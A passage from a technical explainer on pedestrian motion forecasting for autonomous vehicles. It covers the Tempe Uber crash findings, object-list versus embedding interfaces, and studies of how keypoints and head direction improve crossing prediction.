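The third cause would set a limit that a larger model cannot overcome. Suppose that half of the people with a certain track cross the road and half wait. A model that receives only the track can do no better than assign each outcome 50 percent, which gives a loss of one bit per person. Now suppose the model also receives a cue, such as a head turn, that splits these people into two equal groups, and that 80 percent of one group cross and 20 percent of the other do. The lowest possible average loss would fall to 0.72 bits per person. Some newer forecasting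 models add camera features or skeletons to their inputs for this reason.

### Two walkers and one car

In a hypothetical example, two people walk straight towards a kerb at 1.4 metres per second. One will stop there and the other will carry on into the road. Their tracks are the same until the one who will stop starts to slow down, about one second before the kerb. A car is approaching at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) and will reach the crossing point just as they do. It is driving so close to the kerb that one step into the road would cause a collision.

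The distance a car needs to stop is:

*stopping distance = speed × reaction delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)*

| | 1 second of warning | 3 seconds of warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the crossing point | 13.4 m | 40.2 m |
| Deceleration | 6 m/s² (hard) | 3 m/s² (gentle) |
| Distance covered in a 0.3 s delay | 4 m | 4 m |
| Braking distance | 15 m | 30 m |
| Total needed to stop | 19 m | 34 m |

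With one second of warning, the car could not stop in time even if it reacted instantly. Given its reaction delay, it would still be travelling at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h) when it reached the crossing point. With three seconds of warning, it could stop gently with 6 metres to spare.

Three seconds before the kerb, a constant-velocity model predicts that both people will walk into the road, so a car relying on it would stop for both. A learned forecaster has to give them the same scores, so the planner brakes for both or neither. Their tracks begin to differ only in the last second, when a steady pace starts to suggest that a person will cross, because someone who meant to stop would be slowing down. The filter also needs a few frames to distinguish a real change of pace from noise.

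The outcome depends heavily on the layout of the street. If the person had to walk another metre to reach the car's path, the car would have 0.7 seconds more, which is barely enough to stop by braking hard and not enough to stop gently. Parked cars or a cycle lane would add more time if the sensors could still detect the person past them.

A cue three seconds ahead would therefore be valuable, even if it were as uncertain as the early head turns in the treadmill experiment. However, a car that acted on it would sometimes slow for people who were going to stop anyway.

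### The crash in Tempe

Track-based forecasting can also fail when the software discards informative motion data. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified her in the seconds before the impact.

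| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
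| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions. Estimating velocity from positions requires at least two of them, so each change discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road.

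The software then fell back on assumptions about each class. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It assumed no destination for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could extrapolate a crossing from the person's observed velocity if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking.

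A human observer would have recognised a person pushing a bicycle and expected her to keep walking. The software could have made a better forecast without recognising the activity. If it had kept an unbroken track of her and assumed constant velocity, it would probably have predicted several seconds before the impact that she would be in the car's path.

The car had time to act on such a forecast. Its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. She was about 48 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

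The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to hold back braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. In such cases the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit her.

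The forecasting failure was only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety culture, weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

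According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed its software after the crash so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and no longer held back emergency braking. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the revised software. The company reported that the software identified the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The revision included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

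Broken tracks remain a problem for forecasters, though they now more often occur because a tracker loses someone behind another object or confuses two people. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAP*, report that nearly all forecasting methods still assume reliable tracks, while most published trackers score below 72 percent on a standard measure of keeping identities consistent. Their model does not use identities. It marks all past detections on the map and works backwards from a road user's current position to reconstruct where that road user probably came from. When the researchers withheld identities, its final error was 11 percent lower than that of a leading forecaster they had fine-tuned for comparison.

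## What the list of tracked objects leaves out

Even a tracker that never lost anyone would pass on only part of what the sensors recorded. In the classical design, the forecaster receives the object list, the map and the traffic-light data, but no camera images. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which many researchers use to train and test forecasters, records each object's identifier, type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist), position, length, width, height, heading and velocity ten times a second, according to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025). Other widely used forecasting benchmarks also mainly supply tracks and maps, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets.

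At any moment, the list of tracked objects represents a pedestrian as one word and about nine numbers. Only some cues affect those numbers.

| Feature of the scene | What remains in the object list |
| --- | --- |
| Posture | Height and width, which change a little if someone crouches or stretches out an arm |
| Gaze and head direction | Nothing, since the heading describes the whole box |
| Carried objects | At most a slightly larger box |
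| Who is with whom | Only what short distances and matching speeds suggest |
| Road surface | Nothing |
| Uncertainty | Often nothing |

A detector calculates a confidence score for every candidate object, but most of this information about uncertainty is lost before the forecast. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to particular steps in the software. Thresholding deletes every candidate below a fixed score. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.49 is deleted, while one who scores 0.51 is treated as no less certain than one who scores 0.99. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes and deletes the others, on the assumption that they all show the same object. The tracker then keeps only one way of matching old boxes to new ones.

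Wang and colleagues also describe work in which forecasts improved when the forecaster received the probability of every class instead of only the most likely class. Uber's software in Tempe acted on only one class at a time.

### What a forecaster cannot recover

Information theory describes this loss with the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the sensor data, *B* the object list that perception computes from it, and *Y* what a pedestrian does next. Then:

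*I(Y; B) ≤ I(Y; X)*

*I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the object list can't contain more information about the pedestrian's next action than the sensor data did, because perception computes the list from that data alone. Likewise, a forecast made from the boxes alone can't contain more information about that action than the boxes do.

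The inequality explains why a larger model would not help in the earlier example, where everyone had identical tracks and half of them crossed. For these people, the track gives zero bits of information about who will cross, while the head turn gives 0.28 bits. A map can add other information, but it can't recover which way a particular person was looking.

However, the inequality limits only the best possible forecaster. Losing information does no harm if it would not have improved the forecast. For someone walking steadily along a pavement, the boxes already contain nearly everything useful. A real model, trained on limited data, may also fail to use information it does receive.

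*MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) reports such a failure. The researchers trained a small planner to choose a car's path over the next five seconds from its recent motion, a route instruction and a panorama from three front cameras. Its average error was 3.3485 metres with real images and 3.3509 metres with blank ones, a difference of about two millimetres. The planner had learned to extrapolate the car's past motion and ignore the images. When the researchers added features from two large pretrained image models, the error rose to 4.34 metres. They had only about 1,600 training clips and shrank each panorama to 384 by 384 pixels, so a planner trained on more clips and sharper images might well have learned to use them. The task was also to plan the car's own path, not to predict a pedestrian's.

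Discarding some information can improve forecasts. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) reports that information about many of the surrounding road users made vehicle forecasts less accurate. The models had learned non-causal associations that varied from one training run to the next. Adding another bottleneck, trained to compress the information about other road users and ignore whatever didn't help, improved forecasts in many cases. This bottleneck learned from the forecasting task what to discard, whereas engineers decide in advance what an object list will leave out.

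### Richer interfaces

The most direct fix is to add fields to the list, such as "looking at phone" or "holding a child's hand". Each field adds only a few numbers, and an engineer can read and check it. Keypoints, the estimated positions of body joints, can represent posture compactly. But someone has to choose every field, label examples and train a model to detect it, and the list still omits any cue that nobody thought of. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer".

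Instead of listing objects, an occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and records whether something fills each one. Wang and colleagues note that this handles irregular shapes and unfamiliar objects well. If a person is carrying a ladder, the grid marks the cells the ladder fills as well as the person's. But it doesn't show which cells belong to the same person or where that person is looking. The grid is also large. A square of 100 by 100 metres with half-metre cells has 40,000 cells, before adding height or future time steps, and most are usually empty.

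When perception outputs a learned embedding for each object or region, training determines what information the embedding keeps. The forecaster takes the embeddings as input, and training passes the forecasting error back through both networks, adjusting each slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If head direction helps to predict crossings, perception may learn to encode it even though nobody labelled it. Thresholding prevents this because a slight change in a detector's score usually leaves the list of boxes unchanged, so the forecasting error provides no direction for adjusting the perception network.

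The data-processing inequality applies to embeddings too, since perception also computes them from the sensor data, so they can still lose a cue, particularly one that rarely matters in the training examples. Wang and colleagues add that embeddings are harder to interpret than boxes and need more data and computing. Embeddings also make the modules depend on each other, because a new perception network would produce numbers with different meanings and the forecaster might need retraining too.

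The purest end-to-end models have no interface, so they have to find what is relevant in an enormous input. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk by the head of Tesla's AI team, puts the input for 30 seconds of driving at about two billion tokens, the units of data that such a network processes. The output is about two tokens, the next steering and acceleration. Elluswamy warned that a network with so much input can pick up spurious correlations.

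### MoST: adding sensor features to boxes

In *MoST*, Mu, Ji and colleagues at Waymo (2024) tested how much a forecaster gains from using sensor data as well as boxes. They gave pedestrians' pose and gaze as an example of cues that boxes miss. Their system adds camera and lidar embeddings to Wayformer, a Waymo forecaster that otherwise uses boxes, a map and traffic lights.

MoST assigns the lidar points inside detected boxes to road users and divides the ground into tiles of 10 by 10 metres. It then groups neighbouring points among the rest into further objects, which may be debris, unusual vehicles or things detected with too little confidence to report.

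Next, MoST adds image features. Segment Anything, a large pretrained network for outlining objects in pictures, converts each camera image into a 64-by-64 grid of embeddings. Calibration data links every lidar point to a place in an image, and so to an embedding. MoST pools the embeddings of all the points in each object or tile, and adds a summary of its shape and position from the lidar points and the box. Another network combines these features across objects and over the past second. It produces one embedding for each road user, tile or other object, several hundred in all. Wayformer receives these along with its usual inputs and forecasts the next eight seconds.

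Besides minADE, Mu and colleagues reported soft mAP, which is higher when a model gives more confidence to paths that match what happened. Soft mAP is averaged over kinds of motion, such as driving straight or turning. They tested versions of MoST that generate 6 or 64 candidate paths, and reduced the output of both to 6.

| Model | minADE | Soft mAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wayformer (no sensor features) | 0.583 m | 0.411 |
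| MoST, 6 candidates | 0.523 m (10.3% lower) | 0.421 (2.4% higher) |
| MoST, 64 candidates | 0.549 m (5.9% lower) | 0.438 (6.6% higher) |

The paper's headline gains, 10.3 percent in minADE and 6.6 percent in soft mAP, thus come from different versions of MoST. The gains were smaller over a stronger baseline. When both models combined the forecasts of three decoders and MoST used only camera features, taken from a different image network, minADE improved by 1.9 percent and soft mAP by 3.7 percent.

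These results don't show that gaze or posture helped. Mu and colleagues also ran a simpler version of MoST, which used only the latest frame, and removed parts of it to see which ones mattered.

| Sensor features added to the usual inputs | minADE | Soft mAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.583 m | 0.411 |
| Lidar only | 0.549 m | 0.421 |
| Camera only | 0.548 m | 0.427 |
| Both | 0.548 m | 0.432 |
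| Both, but none for road users | 0.552 m | 0.427 |
| Both, but none for the ground | 0.551 m | 0.424 |
| Both, but none for other objects | 0.565 m | 0.411 |

Lidar alone produced almost all of the improvement in minADE, though it records the shape of a body and not where the eyes are pointing. Removing all the sensor features of road users, which should include nearly everything about posture and gaze, still left about nine tenths of the improvement in minADE and three quarters of the improvement in soft mAP. The features overlap, so these shares only approximate how much each contributed. The objects that matter most seem to be those missing from the object list, because the gain in soft mAP disappeared when their features were removed.

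Mu and colleagues suggest that "in most cases, the agent box is sufficient" to describe how an object moves, and that a scene contains too few road users for their image features to add much. The design may also have made bodily cues hard to use, because a distant pedestrian covers only a few cells of a 64 by 64 grid, and pooling could blur the little information those cells hold about the head.

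The paper gives no separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. In one scene it shows, MoST predicted that a cyclist might suddenly cross the street and the baseline did not, but one picture isn't enough to tell which cue made the difference. On 4,024 hard scenarios, drawn equally from those where each model had done badly, MoST's soft mAP was 12.4 percent higher than the baseline's, but its minADE was only 3 percent lower.

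The sensor features helped when detections were missing. When the researchers randomly deleted half of the detected boxes, MoST's soft mAP was 0.416, still slightly above the baseline's score with all of its boxes.

### Later tests

A stronger baseline soon matched MoST without any sensor features. In *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of Wayformer and tested it on the same dataset. Its minADE of 0.539 metres equalled that of the three-decoder MoST, and its soft mAP was 0.446, against MoST's 0.440. Training details unrelated to cameras can evidently matter as much as the camera features did.

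Luo and colleagues then added named attributes, using Google's vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to label each road user from camera images. For a pedestrian, the attributes covered jaywalking, riding a scooter or skateboard, and whether the person would cross, turn, stop, wait or stay on the sidewalk in the next three seconds. For a vehicle, they covered the type, the lights and the likely manoeuvre. The software converted the attributes into embeddings and added them to Wayformer's features with a learned weight.

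The minADE fell by 2 percent, to 0.528 metres. It fell by 8 percent in the hardest tenth of scenarios, but this probably overstates the improvement. Luo and colleagues defined the hardest scenarios as those where the baseline had the largest errors, and some of those errors were due to bad luck that another model wouldn't repeat. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing from both models' failures.

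Leaving the questions about future actions off the form changed minADE only from 0.529 to 0.528 metres and did not change soft mAP. Leaving out vehicles' lights lowered soft mAP from 0.457 to 0.449. Brake lights and turn signals are explicit signs that a box omits, whereas the model's prediction of someone's next move may have added little to what Wayformer could already infer from the track. These scores also average over vehicles and pedestrians, so a benefit for pedestrians alone might not show.

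Two studies from 2026 do report results separately by type of road user. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) tested a method that corrects existing forecasters with explicit logical rules. Where the method intervened, errors typically fell for buses, cyclists and pedestrians, sometimes by a lot, while improvements and setbacks roughly balanced for other vehicles. Those other vehicles dominated the dataset, so an overall average would largely hide the benefit to the other groups. However, the method added context through rules, not bodily cues.

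*Li-ViP3D++* (2026) describes a system that jointly detects road users and forecasts their paths, using learned embeddings to connect the two tasks. Its new way of combining camera and lidar data improved on two earlier versions in both detection and forecasting for every class. Bicycles were still among the weakest classes, and they made up only 1 percent of the labelled objects, compared with 42 percent for cars. Learned embeddings can carry any cue, but the system still needs enough examples to learn it.

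### Why developers keep the boxes

Waymo's driving model produces both embeddings and explicit objects. In December 2025, Waymo described the embeddings as the "rich interface" between the model's parts, through which errors pass back to the model's sensor end during training. Waymo uses the objects, their attributes and the road layout for simulation, safety checks and feedback during training.

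Simulation is much easier with explicit objects. An engineer can turn a recorded scene into a new test by moving one box a metre to the left or starting a pedestrian a second later. An embedding is hard to edit by hand because it may have no single number that represents the pedestrian's position. Waymo can generate artificial camera and lidar data from a structured description of a scene. If such a description represents a pedestrian only as a box with a path, nothing in the simulation links where the pedestrian looks to what the pedestrian does next.

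Explicit objects also help to check a driving plan before the car carries it out. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Such a check can stop the car from driving into a pedestrian's forecast path, but it offers less protection if the pedestrian is wrongly forecast to stay on the pavement.

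The other advantage is that faults are easier to find. Understanding AI points out that Waymo's engineers can compare the objects in the model's output with those in the scene. Similarly, the NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe failure almost tenth by tenth of a second because Uber's software had produced a class and a predicted path at every step. A network that output only steering and braking would have left no such record.

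### The argument over end-to-end driving

Elluswamy called the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and said that it can lose critical information, including uncertainty. Tesla's cars no longer depend on an explicit list of vehicles and road boundaries. Instead, one network takes in the camera images and other data and outputs the next action. Elluswamy argued that this also avoids having to write human preferences, such as how early to brake for an obstacle, into code.

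His examples of reading intent came from Tesla's own videos. In one, a car waited for the last of several chickens to finish crossing the road. In another, a car approached some geese that were standing still, then reversed and drove around them. The driving is impressive, but Tesla chose the videos, and they are weak evidence that the network uses bodily cues. A tracker whose list of classes included birds could also have detected that the chickens were moving and the geese were not.

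Elluswamy's answer to the problem of fault-finding is that engineers can examine a mistake using other outputs from the same network, such as objects, traffic lights, a three-dimensional map of occupied space or an explanation in words. But he said that only the control actions matter in the car. If the driving command doesn't depend on a reported object, that object is a less reliable guide to the car's behaviour, because the network could report a pedestrian correctly and still steer as if nobody were there.

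Waymo says it has tried end-to-end models and found them inadequate. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (August 2026) that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing such systems. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants everyone to meet favour a company with a long head start, and that Waymo's experience supports its argument but doesn't settle it. Neither Thirumalai nor Elluswamy offered a comparison in which only the interface differed, and their companies' cars also differ in sensors, maps and training data.

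The designs are more similar than the argument suggests. According to Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how a company trains a network, and that such a network can still have modules. Wayve's design includes a separate safety subsystem, and Tesla's network can output explicit objects, much as Waymo's does.

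## Measuring posture, head direction and gaze from a moving car

Whether a perception system outputs boxes or embeddings, it can include a bodily cue only if the sensors recorded that cue clearly enough. Posture is the easiest to measure because it involves the whole body. Head direction depends on an image patch that may be 20 pixels wide, and gaze on one or two pixels. The difficulty of measuring head direction is a problem for driving because people tend to turn their heads well before their trunk and legs show what they are about to do.

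### Keypoints from cameras and lidar

According to Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022), the company's cars estimate the keypoints of nearby pedestrians and cyclists in real time. The post gives no accuracy figures, but published research shows roughly how accurate such estimates can be.

A camera-based method usually starts with the part of the image inside a pedestrian's box. For each joint, a neural network maps how likely the joint is to be at each point in that area, and the software takes the peak as the joint's position. Together, these positions form a flat skeleton. *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (Galaaoui, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes a common second step, in which another network "lifts" the skeleton into three dimensions. This involves some guesswork because different poses can look the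 same in an image. For example, a forearm pointing towards the camera can cover the same pixels as one pointing away. Using several frames of video narrows down the possibilities.

Lidar measures depth directly. The software isolates the laser points that landed on one person, and a network calculates each joint's position from them. The points lie on the side of the body facing the sensor, while the joints are inside the body, so the network has to learn where a knee is relative to the points on a trouser leg. Labelling joints in three dimensions takes a lot of work, so some researchers use labelled photographs instead. During training, the software projects the network's three-dimensional skeleton onto the photograph and measures how far each joint falls from its label.

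Galaaoui and colleagues list a lowest average joint error of about 5 centimetres on Waymo's public perception data, where people were 14.5 metres from the sensor on average. The same method had an error of 2.8 centimetres on another dataset, in which a person with a head-mounted lidar followed the subject at an average distance of 2.8 metres. The second dataset's training and test clips came from the same recordings, which probably made the task easier.

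A 5-centimetre position error affects estimated head direction much more than estimated trunk lean. If a shoulder is 50 centimetres above the hip, placing it 5 centimetres too far forward adds 6 degrees to the trunk's apparent lean. The nose is only about 10 centimetres in front of the centre of the head, so placing it 5 centimetres too far to one side turns the estimated head direction by 27 degrees. An estimated skeleton can therefore show a lean or a stride fairly well but still be a poor guide to where someone is facing.

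### Distance, darkness, clothing and occlusion

A lidar sends beams at fixed angles, so the number of beams that hit a person falls with the square of the distance. The average person in Waymo's data returned 384 points. Someone who returned that many at 14.5 metres would return about 96 at 29 metres and 43 at 43.5 metres, spread over the whole body.

Waymo's 2023 public challenge, *Pose Estimation*, required keypoints only up to 25 metres from the car, although the roof lidar in the same dataset has a range of about 70 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 25 metres in less than two seconds, and in the earlier example of two people walking to a kerb, it needed 34 metres to stop gently. Another public dataset, LiDARHuman26M, covers 12 to 28 metres and shows only 13 people performing 20 everyday activities, according to Galaaoui and colleagues. These ranges are limits of public tests,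 and Waymo may estimate keypoints further away in its own cars.

Average joint errors also leave out the joints that a model fails to find. The Waymo challenge instead counted each unmatched joint as a 25-centimetre error. LPFormer, a model that uses only lidar, scored 15.2 centimetres on this measure, though its average error for matched joints was 5.9 centimetres. That would mean nearly half of the joints in the score had no match, either because the model missed them or because it placed joints where there was no label. On a different part of the data, the same calculation for LPFormer gives about a fifth.

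Camera images can also fail to yield a usable skeleton for many pedestrians. In *SGNetPose+*, Ghiya, AlShami and Kalita (2025) ran a standard keypoint detector on two collections of video filmed from cars, PIE and the older JAAD. Keeping only the pedestrians with a usable skeleton cut the JAAD training data from 200 batches to 59 and the PIE training data from 524 to 433. They attribute this loss to the low quality of some bounding boxes.

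A lidar supplies its own light, so it can still measure posture at night, while a camera may not get enough light to show a face. A car might then detect that someone is leaning forward but not which way the person is looking.

Loose clothing makes joints harder to locate. For example, laser points on a long coat give little information about where the knees are. Carried objects add points that the software can mistake for part of the body. Galaaoui and colleagues also show that stray points persist around a pedestrian's feet in Waymo's data, which can make it harder to detect the first step into the road.

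When a parked car hides someone's legs, a network can estimate the missing joints from the visible ones. The estimate is only a typical leg position for that upper body, so it cannot show whether this person has lifted a foot. Partial skeletons are still useful for detection. Waymo says that keypoints help its cars recognise a person from a single arm or leg, for example when someone is stepping out of a vehicle.

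A model may also need retraining when a company changes its sensors. Galaaoui and colleagues report that models trained on Waymo's data often fail on data from a different lidar, because point density, range and noise differ.

### The skeleton as a graph

A single skeleton shows a pose, but forecasting also depends on how the pose is changing. Many models therefore represent a sequence of skeletons as a graph in which each joint in each frame is a node. Edges connect joints that share a bone and connect each joint to itself in the next frame.

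Li and Wang (2026), in *STC-MGNet*, use a standard form of this method. Within each frame, a layer of the network calculates:

*H = σ(A₁XW₁ + A₂XW₂ + A₃XW₃)*

*X* is a table with one row per joint, which initially contains the joint's coordinates. For each joint, the three *A* matrices select the row for the joint itself, the rows for its neighbours towards the centre of the body, and the rows for its neighbours away from the centre. Training sets the weights in the *W* matrices, and *σ* is a simple non-linear function. For a knee, the layer combines the knee's numbers with those of the hip and the ankle, using different weights for each.

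A second operation combines each joint's numbers over five successive frames. Together, the two operations can detect the shoulders moving ahead of the hips, as they do when the man at the kerb starts to lean. Repeating the operations spreads information further along the body and over longer periods. Finally, the network averages over all joints and frames to produce one embedding for the person.

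Li and Wang's network also learns which joints and frames to weight more heavily. It calculates a number between 0 and 1 for each joint and multiplies the joint's features by it, then does the same for each frame. In principle, this lets a brief movement of one leg stand out from a second of standing still.

### Keypoints in two million examples

Waymo ran the largest of these tests of what skeletons add to tracks. In *Pedestrian Crossing Action Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 2,039,520 examples from the company's own data and tested it on another 918,049. The pedestrian was crossing in about 30 percent of the examples.

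The model received the pedestrian's track over the past two seconds, sampled ten times a second, along with the lanes, the traffic signs and the tracks of other road users. It also received the pedestrian's keypoints, each with a visibility score, for the same 20 frames. A separate model had estimated these keypoints from lidar. A graph network like the one above turned the keypoints into an embedding, and an attention layer combined the pedestrian's features with those of the surroundings. The model then output the probability that the pedestrian was crossing and six possible paths over the next four seconds.

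The researchers added three more tasks during training to help the keypoint network learn how bodies move. In the first, a jigsaw puzzle, they cut each two-second sequence into four pieces and shuffled them, and the network had to identify which of the 24 possible orders they had used. They shuffled only the positions of the joints relative to the centre of the body, so the network could not find the answer by following the person's path. In the second task, the network predicted where each joint would move next. The third, known as contrastive learning, trained it to produce similar embeddings for two shuffled versions of the same sequence and different embeddings for different sequences.

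The baseline was TNT, a forecaster that chooses likely end points and then generates a path to each. It used the tracks and the map but no keypoints.

| Model | Crossing recognition (accuracy) | minADE | minFDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TNT, paths only | – | 0.404 m | 0.703 m |
| TNT, both tasks | 0.959 | 0.418 m | 0.733 m |
| With keypoints, recognition only | 0.960 | – | – |
| With keypoints, paths only | – | 0.397 m | 0.704 m |
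| With keypoints, both tasks | 0.963 | 0.382 m | 0.682 m |
| Plus the jigsaw | 0.979 | 0.392 m | 0.685 m |
| Plus the jigsaw and joint prediction | 0.978 | 0.384 m | 0.665 m |
| Plus all three extra tasks | 0.980 | 0.373 m | 0.638 m |

The full model made about half as many recognition errors as the baseline, 2.0 percent versus 4.1 percent. Most of that improvement came from the extra training tasks. Keypoints alone raised accuracy only from 0.959 to 0.963, and adding the jigsaw task raised it to 0.979. The skeletons evidently contained useful information that the network did not learn to extract when trained on two million crossing labels alone.

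The path forecasts depended more on training the two tasks together. Adding keypoints to a model that only forecast paths lowered minADE by less than a centimetre and did not improve minFDE. Also training the models to recognise crossings made TNT's path forecasts worse but improved the keypoint model's. The full model's minADE was 3 centimetres, or 8 percent, lower than that of the best version of TNT.

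Keypoints could help partly by locating a person more precisely than a noisy box does, which has little to do with posture. A second test suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because the full model still reduced minFDE from 0.494 to 0.442 metres on Waymo's public data, where people had drawn the boxes by hand. However, neither model had a map in that test, so keypoints may have contributed more than they would have alongside one.

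The accuracy figures are for an easier problem than the one a driver faces. The task was to recognise whether a pedestrian was crossing at that moment, and someone walking across a traffic lane usually is, so a model with no information about posture could already get 96 percent right. The results do not show how well either model would predict which of two people at a kerb will step out three seconds later.

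Some of the paper's examples come closer to that problem. In one, a pedestrian was bending down in the road to pick something up, and keypoints lowered the estimated probability of crossing from 0.52 to 0.20. In another, a pedestrian stopped waving and began to turn towards the road, and keypoints raised the probability from 0.29 to 0.61. The researchers say a skeleton shows such a turn earlier than a track does, but they chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how much earlier the model detected crossings on average.

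### Smaller tests of posture

Ghiya and colleagues compared a forecaster that used only bounding boxes with one that also used skeletons, on the same pedestrians. The models predicted where each person's box would be in the video over the next 1.5 seconds. Skeletons reduced the mean squared error by 9.7 percent on JAAD and by 1.3 percent on PIE. Squaring the errors exaggerates the improvement. The typical error on JAAD fell by only about 5 percent, from 19.6 to 18.6 pixels. The test excluded everyone without a usable skeleton, so the results don't cover the people who were hardest to see.

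When the researchers replaced the joint positions with the angles between limbs, the error on JAAD was 5 percent higher than with boxes alone. Angles do not change when a whole body moves across the image, which suggests that some of the benefit of keypoints came from their positions. AlShami, Boult and Kalita (2026) report the opposite result in *GATEPose* for a different task, predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. Adding orientation angles to poses and boxes improved their model significantly, and they argue that angles are steadier when the camera car is moving.

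Li and Wang tested the crossing task with different combinations of inputs. Each version used about one second of data on the pedestrian. The table gives accuracy, with the area under the ROC curve in brackets (0.5 is no better than guessing). The JAAD figures are for the JAAD-beh subset.

| Inputs | JAAD-beh | PIE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pose | 0.62 (0.59) | 0.82 (0.89) |
| Pose and image around the pedestrian | 0.67 (0.56) | 0.83 (0.89) |
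| Pose and the car's own speed | 0.64 (0.60) | 0.85 (0.89) |
| All three | 0.70 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.88) |

Pose alone was of little use on JAAD-beh. The published scores imply that about 63 percent of those pedestrians crossed, so a program that always predicted a crossing would have been right slightly more often than the pose-only model. On PIE, pose alone separated the two groups about as well as the full model did, since the areas are almost equal. The full model's higher accuracy there may come mainly from a better cut-off between "crossing" and "not crossing". Li and Wang did not test a version that used only boxes, so the table does not show what posture adds to a track of boxes.

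Researchers are also producing much more skeleton data. AlShami and colleagues used a keypoint detector to label joints in 25,000 sequences from JAAD and 72,000 from PIE. *Waymo-3DSkelMo* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the movements of pedestrians in more than 800 of Waymo's recorded scenes, which total over 14,000 seconds and contain an average of 27 people each. Because Waymo's own labels cover few frames, the researchers fitted a model of the human body to the lidar points and used a second model, trained on human movement, to make the sequences smooth and realistic.

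This approach provides enough data to study how groups of people move together. But part of each estimated movement comes from a model of how people typically move, not from the lidar measurements. That model could smooth away a brief hesitation at the kerb or an abandoned first step, which are the details a car would most need to learn.

### Head direction

The skeletons in these studies contain little information about the head. In SGNetPose+, for instance, the only head keypoint is the nose. Systems that estimate head direction therefore usually crop the head from the image and classify the crop directly, which works only if it has enough pixels.

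Suppose a camera has 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view, or 64 pixels per degree. An object's angular width in degrees is roughly 57.3 times its width divided by its distance. A head 16 centimetres wide and an iris 12 millimetres wide would then appear as follows.

| Distance | Head | Iris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 59 pixels | 4.4 pixels |
| 20 m | 29 pixels | 2.2 pixels |
| 30 m | 20 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
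| 50 m | 12 pixels | 0.9 pixels |

In the 2014 pavement experiment, head movements gave an average of 3.8 seconds' warning. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 53 metres in that time, and at that distance a head is 11 pixels wide in the camera image. Blur, darkness and image compression would reduce the usable detail further, while a camera with a narrower field of view would capture more.

Older systems were imprecise. Theisen and colleagues cite Rehder and colleagues, who in 2014 estimated head direction from camera images with an average error of 19 degrees. A year later, Flohr and colleagues reported errors of 19 to 21 degrees for heads and bodies. If a pedestrian is looking at something 20 metres away, an error of 19 degrees moves the estimated point by about 7 metres, far enough that a system could mistake a look at an approaching car for a look at a shop on the corner.

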